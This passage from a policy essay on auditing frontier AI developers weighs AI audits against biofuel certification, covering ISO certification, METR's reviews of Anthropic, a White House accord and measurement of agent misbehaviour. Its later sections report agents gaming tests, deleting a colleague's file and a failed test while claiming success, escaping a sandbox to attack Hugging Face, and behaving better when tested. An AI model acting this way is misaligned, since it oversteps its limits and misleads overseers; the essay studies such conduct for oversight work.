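| Who ensures that auditors are competent? | General requirements in 2010 grew into rules on selecting and training auditors by 2022 | One scheme's auditors had made none of the farm visits that its rules called for |
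| Does competition lower quality? | Newer schemes could aim for the legal minimum | Businesses could hide a failed audit when they switched schemes |
| Can the regulator raise standards? | Schemes have had to report every year since 2015 | The Commission did not supervise schemes after recognising them |

The most serious omission from Faveri and Auld's biofuel case is fraud. The case also leaves out the European Court of Auditors' 2016 report. Faveri and Auld mainly describe what the rules required, and the rules did improve, but a collector with forged slips can satisfy better rules too. They say that their cases are not comprehensive and that they do not mean to endorse audits. Still, anyone who designed AI audits from this case alone would prepare for honest firms that struggle with paperwork and overlook firms that hide things.

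The worry about cost also matters less for frontier developers than for small businesses, because a company that spends billions on computing power can afford an audit. When Canada tightened its food safety rules, the government expected small businesses to write 13,915 new safety plans over ten years and larger ones to write only 39, because most larger firms already had a plan.

In the Canadian privacy case, the regulator might prevent a race to the bottom by deciding what a privacy assessment must contain, so Faveri and Auld expect auditors to compete only on price. That may be too optimistic, because price competition in Gujarat produced unreliable reports even though the rules specified the measurements.

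People at the workshop said some audit firms were turning down AI work or taking a long time over it. Nobody had settled whether to audit the model, the data or the company's policies, or what counted as a pass. Some participants feared that strict early rules would drive out small firms, while others wanted to start auditing and improve the rules later. The EU started early with biofuel and issued detailed audit rules 11 years after it recognised the first schemes. Starting early is reasonable if the law also sets dates for the improvements.

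Faveri and Auld's four questions would apply to audits of either inputs or outcomes. The Canadian bill was mostly about inputs, since it required companies to set up measures against harm and monitor them.

### Lessons from experts in other fields

In early 2023 a UK government unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), asked experts in aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices, sustainability and other fields what makes certification work. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports these conclusions:

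- Certification tends to mature last, after principles, standards and methods of assessment.
- Engineers and users need some knowledge of auditing, as well as the auditors.
- A scheme has to resist a race to the bottom but still be able to change, for example by expelling a poor certification body.
- Good schemes are open about their methods, adapt to new conditions and work across borders.
- Companies, auditors and the people affected should all help to shape a scheme.
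- Continual monitoring helps a scheme cope with complex products.

The first lesson is the most useful, because a certificate means little until people agree on what it certifies. When CDEI wrote, ISO had not yet approved ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO has since published it, but settling the remaining details can take years, as it did when the EU had to define "highly biodiverse grassland".

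CDEI also found that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may go out of date. A statement that a developer reviews every release might hold for a year, but one that a particular version of a model refuses certain requests could be out of date as soon as the developer changes a filter.

Two of the lessons are about outcomes. Aviation rules increasingly state what a company must achieve and let it choose the method, and CDEI warns that a badly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour. Most of the other advice is about how to run a scheme.

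CDEI notes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where safety concerns led governments to impose rules. But aviation has also had serious failures of oversight. Before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the American regulator had gradually let Boeing certify more of its own work, until the company was approving 96% of the plane's parts (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

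The lessons are also too general to settle hard choices. For example, CDEI wants accreditation standards high enough to ensure quality but low enough to let new firms in. Few people would disagree, but a government would still have to decide how many audit firms to license.

### How far an auditor should look inside a company

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check a frontier developer's claims about safety and security. The auditors would also judge the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they stand to gain from more of this work.

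Some researchers argue that an audit of an AI developer should cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the overall risk. A developer's public model may be well controlled while its staff use a riskier one internally. The developer may change the settings after the test, or combine components that are safe only when used separately. It may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights poorly secured. Farm audits similarly miss indirect land-use change.

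Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate to outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
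| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with a partial view of the model's workings, internal safety documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Records of computing power show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring tools or hardware, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
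| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer secretly trains a large model. An auditor at either of the first two levels would probably not find out. At AAL-3, the auditor compares the computing power available with its declared uses. If the developer's chips can do 100 units of work a month, and it reports 60 for training and 30 for serving customers, it has to explain the other 10. (The figures are invented.)

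This accounting of computing power is much like checking a mass balance, except that an auditor who can count the chips knows roughly how much computing they can do, while no one has a comparable estimate for the used oil from 400 restaurants. It has the same weakness, because the account still balances if the developer rents more chips through another company and leaves them out of its records. AAL-4 therefore adds hardware inspections and rewards for employees who report unaccounted computing power.

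Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. In the audits available soonest, auditors therefore assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which is a large assumption after frauds like Gen-X's in American biofuel.

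Some of the rules Brundage and colleagues propose would be stricter than those for biofuel. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. A finding would lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer held, whereas in the Chinese biodiesel case, doubtful proofs stayed valid. A public-interest body would inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from poor ones. At AAL-3, the audited company could no longer pay for the audit.

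The researchers' proposals draw on food safety, product testing, safety engineering, aviation, penetration testing (in which hired experts try to break into a computer system) and financial auditing. They do not draw on sustainability certification, where the Chinese biodiesel case shows how quickly evidence can disappear. AI developers can likewise delete the logs of a training run, so audit rules should require developers to keep them for a set period.

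At every level, the auditor mainly checks inputs, such as safeguards, records and decisions. Tests of the model come closer to measuring outcomes, but they take place under artificial conditions. Incident records, which the auditor can see from AAL-2 upwards, are the main evidence of past harm.

### Does the developer follow its own safety framework?

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose a narrower check. An outside reviewer would establish whether a developer does what its safety framework says. Whether the framework is good enough is a question for a separate adequacy review. A compliance review could work as follows:

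1. The developer chooses a reviewer. The large accounting firms know how to run such reviews and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI. Firms that test models have the expertise but have not done compliance reviews, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two.
2. The two sides agree on the evidence, which can range from organisation charts and board minutes to staff interviews, system logs and new tests of the models.
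3. The developer or a consultant turns each commitment into an objective and a set of controls, meaning specific measures that a reviewer can look for.
4. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls and reports any failures.
5. The developer decides what to publish and whether to delay a release until it has fixed the problems.

Homewood and colleagues illustrate the third step with a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. The objective is to keep the safety case accurate after the model's release, and the controls include naming two employees to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control yes or no. These controls are all inputs, so a developer could get a "yes" on every one even if its safety case was wrong.

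The usefulness of a review depends heavily on how ambitious it is. In the most modest version, an accounting firm reads high-level documents. The Commission's early recognition of biofuel schemes also relied on documents. The developer announces that a review took place but need not publish the result, so it could advertise a review that found serious breaches. In the fullest version, specialists join the accountants and use technical evidence, and the developer publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it complies in key areas.

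Even a thorough reviewer may hear little from employees who fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a release. Vague wording also hinders reviews. For example, Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so the company complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend that developers specify when they must consult an expert.

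### Complying with a weak framework

A developer can also pass a check against its own safety framework because the framework promises very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all the others would score 54%. A developer could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still meet few of the criteria. The exact scores depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

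Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, but once uses only one team. Another promises to "consider appropriate testing" and does none. In a review of whether developers kept their promises, the first would fail and the second would pass. If customers see only the result, the more careful developer looks worse and has a reason to weaken its promise.

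Faveri and Auld describe a case in which a standard was too narrow. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 people. An audit firm had checked a factory in the building against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure.

Homewood and colleagues partly answer the objection by keeping adequacy separate and suggesting that reviewers point out vague commitments. Brundage and colleagues would also judge developers against outside standards, because verifying a trivial claim has little value. This requires more judgement from the auditor, and that judgement is hard to re-check.

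A compliance review is still useful because it can catch a developer that writes a strict framework and ignores it when a competitor is about to release a model. The published result should state what the developer promised and whether it kept that promise. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a developer that passed had made strict commitments or weak ones.

### Certificates that require good results

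Papakonstantinou and colleagues would look beyond inputs and also require evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects. They compared ten existing laws, standards and other tools and found that none requires it. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for independent assurance but "none" for impact. For an AI tool that reads X-rays, most current certificates would cover how the company tests and monitors it. The proposed certificate would also require evidence that patients receive better diagnoses.

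The certificate would have several tiers, like LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A building collects points for energy, water, materials and other features, and can earn one of four grades without being perfect at everything. Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow medicine's ranking of evidence, which runs from expert opinion at the bottom to randomised trials and reviews of many studies at the top. A new AI product could start at the lowest tier and move up as evidence of its benefits accumulated.

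One objection is that companies cannot yet measure the effects of their safety practices. Researchers who propose tiered certification reply that frontier developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a third party could verify. That makes the lowest tier feasible, but most of this evidence concerns inputs or laboratory tests, so the entry certificate would resemble the certificates these researchers criticise. The higher tiers need measures of benefit that the researchers themselves consider immature.

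A model's benefits also reveal little about its rare dangers. The model behind an excellent X-ray tool might help someone else plan an attack, but hospital data would show only that patients were doing better.

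## Certificates and outside reviews of AI developers so far

Frontier developers can already obtain a certificate for how they manage AI, but the audit does not determine whether their models are safe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has gone further at one developer, Anthropic, by reading internal documents and assessing the company's own estimate of its risks. Since September 2026, six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors, but most of the terms have not yet been written.

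### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It describes how an organisation should run its AI work but lets the organisation decide what its AI systems must achieve. A company has to name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls, check its own performance and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing, event logs and information for users. A company may leave out a control if it explains why in its statement of applicability.

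The audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's policies and risk assessments to check whether the system is documented, then interviews staff and samples records to find out whether staff follow it. The company must close any serious gap the auditor finds before it can receive the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

As with biofuel, the company chooses and pays the certification body. But accreditation is more developed: national accreditation bodies already approve certification bodies for this work, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what their auditors need to know.

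Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate from Schellman, an American audit firm. Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold certificates for some of their AI services. Each certificate has a scope statement naming the activities or products that the auditor examined. Amazon's first certificate, from November 2024, covered four cloud services, including one that gives customers access to models from several developers and another that transcribes speech. Such a certificate is useful to customers of the covered services, but it provides no information about a model that a company is still training, or uses only in-house, unless the scope includes that work.

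A wide scope would not remove the main limitation, which is that the company sets its own limits for acceptable risk. Suppose one developer decides that a model must refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests in a test, and another settles for 60%. Both run the test, record a result just above their limit and have a manager sign the release form. An auditor would find in both cases that the company had defined a criterion, applied it and kept the evidence. Both could pass, although the second model answers eight times as many dangerous requests. (The figures are invented.)

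The certificate still has some value, because a company seeking it would have to decide who may stop a release and what to do after an incident, if it had not already done so. But Coglianese and Lazer expected a regulator to judge whether a firm's management plan was good enough, and no regulator does that here. The certificate also doesn't count as proof of compliance with the EU's AI law, so developers seek it mainly to reassure business customers.

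Some auditors are adding tests of the product itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' association and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, the data-protection audit, with a certificate for AI agents that requires technical testing every quarter. Certification then checks a system's behaviour more directly, at least for the agents that companies buy and under test conditions.

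### The risk estimate that METR reviewed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) on the dangers from its models, including some it had not released. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

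The rating rests on a chain of claims. In outline, Anthropic argues that:

- its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing;
- the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much harm;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
- misalignment that appears only in certain situations is also unlikely to do much harm;
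- if something does go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is weaker for the most worrying case, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would contain such misalignment. The argument for that case therefore depends heavily on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe, or on the misalignment not existing.

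*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) set out METR's view on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public version, and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not test the models or inspect the monitoring system for this review. They resembled a biofuel auditor who reads a mill's confidential accounts without visiting the mill.

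The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that appear only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

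The reason for a low risk rating matters because capabilities change quickly. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly if nothing stopped it, and the safeguards have a 50% chance of failing. The overall risk is 1 in 2,000. If the next model is more capable and the 1% figure rises to 25%, the risk becomes 1 in 80, even though the developer's safety work is as good as before.

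Many certified palm oil plantations lost little forest because they had little left to clear, which made their records similarly hard to interpret. With AI, the opportunity for harm instead grows with each generation of models, so a developer with weak safeguards can have a good record for years and then suddenly lose it.

Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence might be misleading. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than its tests showed, and relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Models might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and behave better during them. Farm auditors may have a similar problem with farmers, who might know the date of a visit, but not with the fields they inspect.

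Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments on the draft led Jurkovic and colleagues to make only minor changes, such as clearer wording, and they changed none of their conclusions. This is a good sign, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have vetoed or redacted a harsher review, and a veto may influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

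### More access and more redactions

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues began work before this announcement and did not have that access.

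METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times, under different terms. "Automated R&D" in the table means AI systems take over AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to control.

| METR's review | What METR could see | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, report of February 2026 | Additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
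| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Risk was probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| Automated R&D, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and the last from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The table also shows that METR disputes some of what it receives. In February it rejected the argument, and in November it accepted the overall rating but doubted whether Anthropic had interpreted its own warning sign correctly.

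Greater access did not let the public see more of the evidence. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

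Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, which makes the review another credence quality, one they can't check for themselves. The palm oil research didn't require this trust, because anyone could download the satellite images and repeat the analysis. METR's table of redactions is a useful compromise because, unlike a biofuel certificate, it at least lets readers see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

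### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

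The point about authority is the most persuasive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic also has no obligation to delay a model after a bad review. METR's published record partly addresses the concern about closeness, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have rejected the February argument.

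The company's management also chooses the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, which recommends that it do so next time. A reviewer appointed by the trust would depend less on the managers whose work it judged. Practice elsewhere is no more standardised. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to confidential information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

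Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different concern, that talk of "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way of checking it. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and no settled method exists for measuring that risk. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

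METR's reviewers give an expert opinion on an argument, much as a scientist reviews a paper, so their work is closer to peer review than to an audit. Re-checks like those in Gujarat would therefore be hard to apply. A developer could still give two teams the same evidence and publish both opinions, which would show readers how much the opinions depend on judgement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The two-page document followed a series of incidents in which models had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

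1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

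The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

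Oddly, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Some auditors may therefore help decide what they will later check, or agree on a fee before anyone knows how much work is involved. A company could also have good reasons to start early, since an experienced auditor can point out when a draft standard is too vague to test.

Several basic questions remain open:

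| Question | What the companies have agreed | What is not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Each company hires its own | Who is qualified, and which business ties rule a firm out |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company, as the client | Any protection for an auditor who reports bad news |
| What are the criteria? | Whether the company's internal controls work | A common standard for all six companies |
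| What does the public see? | A timetable for the controls | Whether anyone outside the company will see the auditor's findings |
| What follows a failure? | The board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem | A deadline for doing so, or any outside consequence |

The auditor's task is unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. Under the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models continuously. An ISO auditor who samples records and a METR team that studies the models might both satisfy the accord, but they would produce very different evidence.

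The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. By contrast, a biofuel supplier without a valid certificate can't count the fuel towards its quota. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged in the text that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

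The accord may still be useful. A board that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know, and all six companies have accepted that their own staff shouldn't be the only judges.

### Nobody checks the auditors

Desai's main criticism is that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or specifying who may carry them out. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers. A customer who saw only a favourable report might take it as approval of the whole system.

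Desai proposes setting minimum qualifications for assessors and requiring them to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods, submit to independent quality reviews and state in their reports what they left out. These proposals are sensible, and the EU's repeated delays in accrediting biofuel auditors are a reason to settle such rules early.

Desai is also the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and certified Anthropic to ISO/IEC 42001. Stricter rules on who may audit would favour established firms like hers over newcomers and non-profit research groups. Her criticism may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with the remedy. Accreditation can show that a firm is competent to audit procedures, but METR's most important finding concerned the strength of an argument about model behaviour. Desai accepts that the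 work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

### What the law requires

EU law comes closest to requiring outside tests. Under the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The act doesn't require the evaluators to be outsiders. Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

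Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the law. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage of evaluators leads to fewer checks. The developer also chooses the evaluator. The duty covers tests of the model, so no outsider has to examine whether the company follows its whole safety framework.

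The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to decide to use these powers, but officials never had them over the biodiesel plants in China.

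California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law.

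California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework. A developer could therefore be fined for skipping an outside review it had promised, but it apparently complies with the law if it promises little and reports that no outsider took part.

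## Can the outcome of an AI developer's safety work be measured?

A developer's promises and procedures would matter less if outsiders could measure how much harm its models did. Biofuel regulators don't measure emissions on farms because the readings vary too much and are too expensive. AI models are easier to observe than soil, and several organisations already publish figures on how the models behave.

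### How often AI agents cheat in tests

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan tests each agent in 25 scenarios, repeats every variant five times and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

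The test covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
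| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate describes a single model rather than a developer. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single figure for Google would depend on which models were included. The margins of error are also wide enough to leave the order of the best models uncertain, though not the gap between the top and bottom of the table. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

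An average cheating rate can hide how a model cheats. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others gets the same 4% score as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. Customers could work around the first model's weakness once they knew about it, but not the second's. The rate also counts a harmless shortcut the same as deleting a colleague's file.

The ranking changes with the hazard. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted these attacks best, with a 2.3% chance that one would succeed, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Attackers had a 94.3% chance of succeeding against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts.

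Gray Swan is more independent of the developers than a biofuel auditor is of a mill, because it pays for its public tests itself and a developer can't replace it with a more lenient tester. But it also sells private evaluations to developers, so it has some reason not to offend them. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

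A low rate is a good sign for one kind of behaviour. It may also indicate how a model behaves elsewhere, since InternetUA reports that in Anthropic's research, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But it provides no information about the developer's security or about models that only its staff use.

### The same behaviour counted in different ways

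The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and published the results in July 2026. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), all five tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's, the reverse of Gray Swan's ranking, but AISI tested older models on a narrower set of tasks.

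AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Another AI model reads the full record of each run and looks for such actions. Because this monitor can miss some, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. It also tried the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, which makes a rough correction possible. If a monitor catches 80% of the known cases and reports a rate of 8%, the true rate is closer to 10%, provided that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. (The figures are invented.)

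The choice of denominator can greatly change a measured cheating rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of their successes involved cheating. NIST, the American standards institute, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the records from a similar set of exercises. Because NIST counted all records and not only successes, a fairer figure to compare with its 0.3% is 15%, since Kouremetis's models succeeded in about 42 of every 100 runs and cheated in about 15 of those 42. That is still about 50 times NIST's rate. Different models and ways of detecting cheating may explain part of the gap, and NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected.

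Rates also depend on what testers tell the model. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A developer could therefore improve its published rate by adding to its test prompts a stern warning that its customers never use.

Records of real work come closer to measuring an outcome. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public collection and from Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so they may not be typical.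 They also show the agents' misbehaviour more clearly than any damage that resulted.

### Counting incidents

An incident is a real outcome, but people learn from it only after the harm is done. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July.

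In this case the victim was another company, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them. It is also unclear whether to count the attack as one incident or 1,200.

Counting reported incidents can penalise a developer for detecting and disclosing them. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents in a year and detects 45, while another has 100 and detects ten. If both report every incident they detect, the first looks more than four times as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents and monitored its models much more closely. The count also grows with the number of users, so it needs to be divided by a measure of use, such as the number of tasks, which usually only the developer can supply.

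Collecting reports from users makes measurement less dependent on developers, but the reports can be unreliable and unrepresentative. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that people described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 41% of them negligible and 3% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come mainly from sites popular with programmers, so coding mistakes are much more likely to appear than bad medical advice.

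The worst incidents may be the least likely to be on any list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from an organisation that tests models, includes 25 cases with elements of both overreach and deception. In none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. This is reassuring about the agents in the collection, but if an agent had erased the evidence, its case would probably not be there.

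### What a record without failures can prove

For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is nothing to count. Testers can still work out how high the failure rate could be. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

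(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a model cheated in none of 475 runs, its true cheating rate could have been as high as 0.6%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs, testers need about 300,000 runs with no failures. If one failure occurs, they need about 474,000 runs in total.

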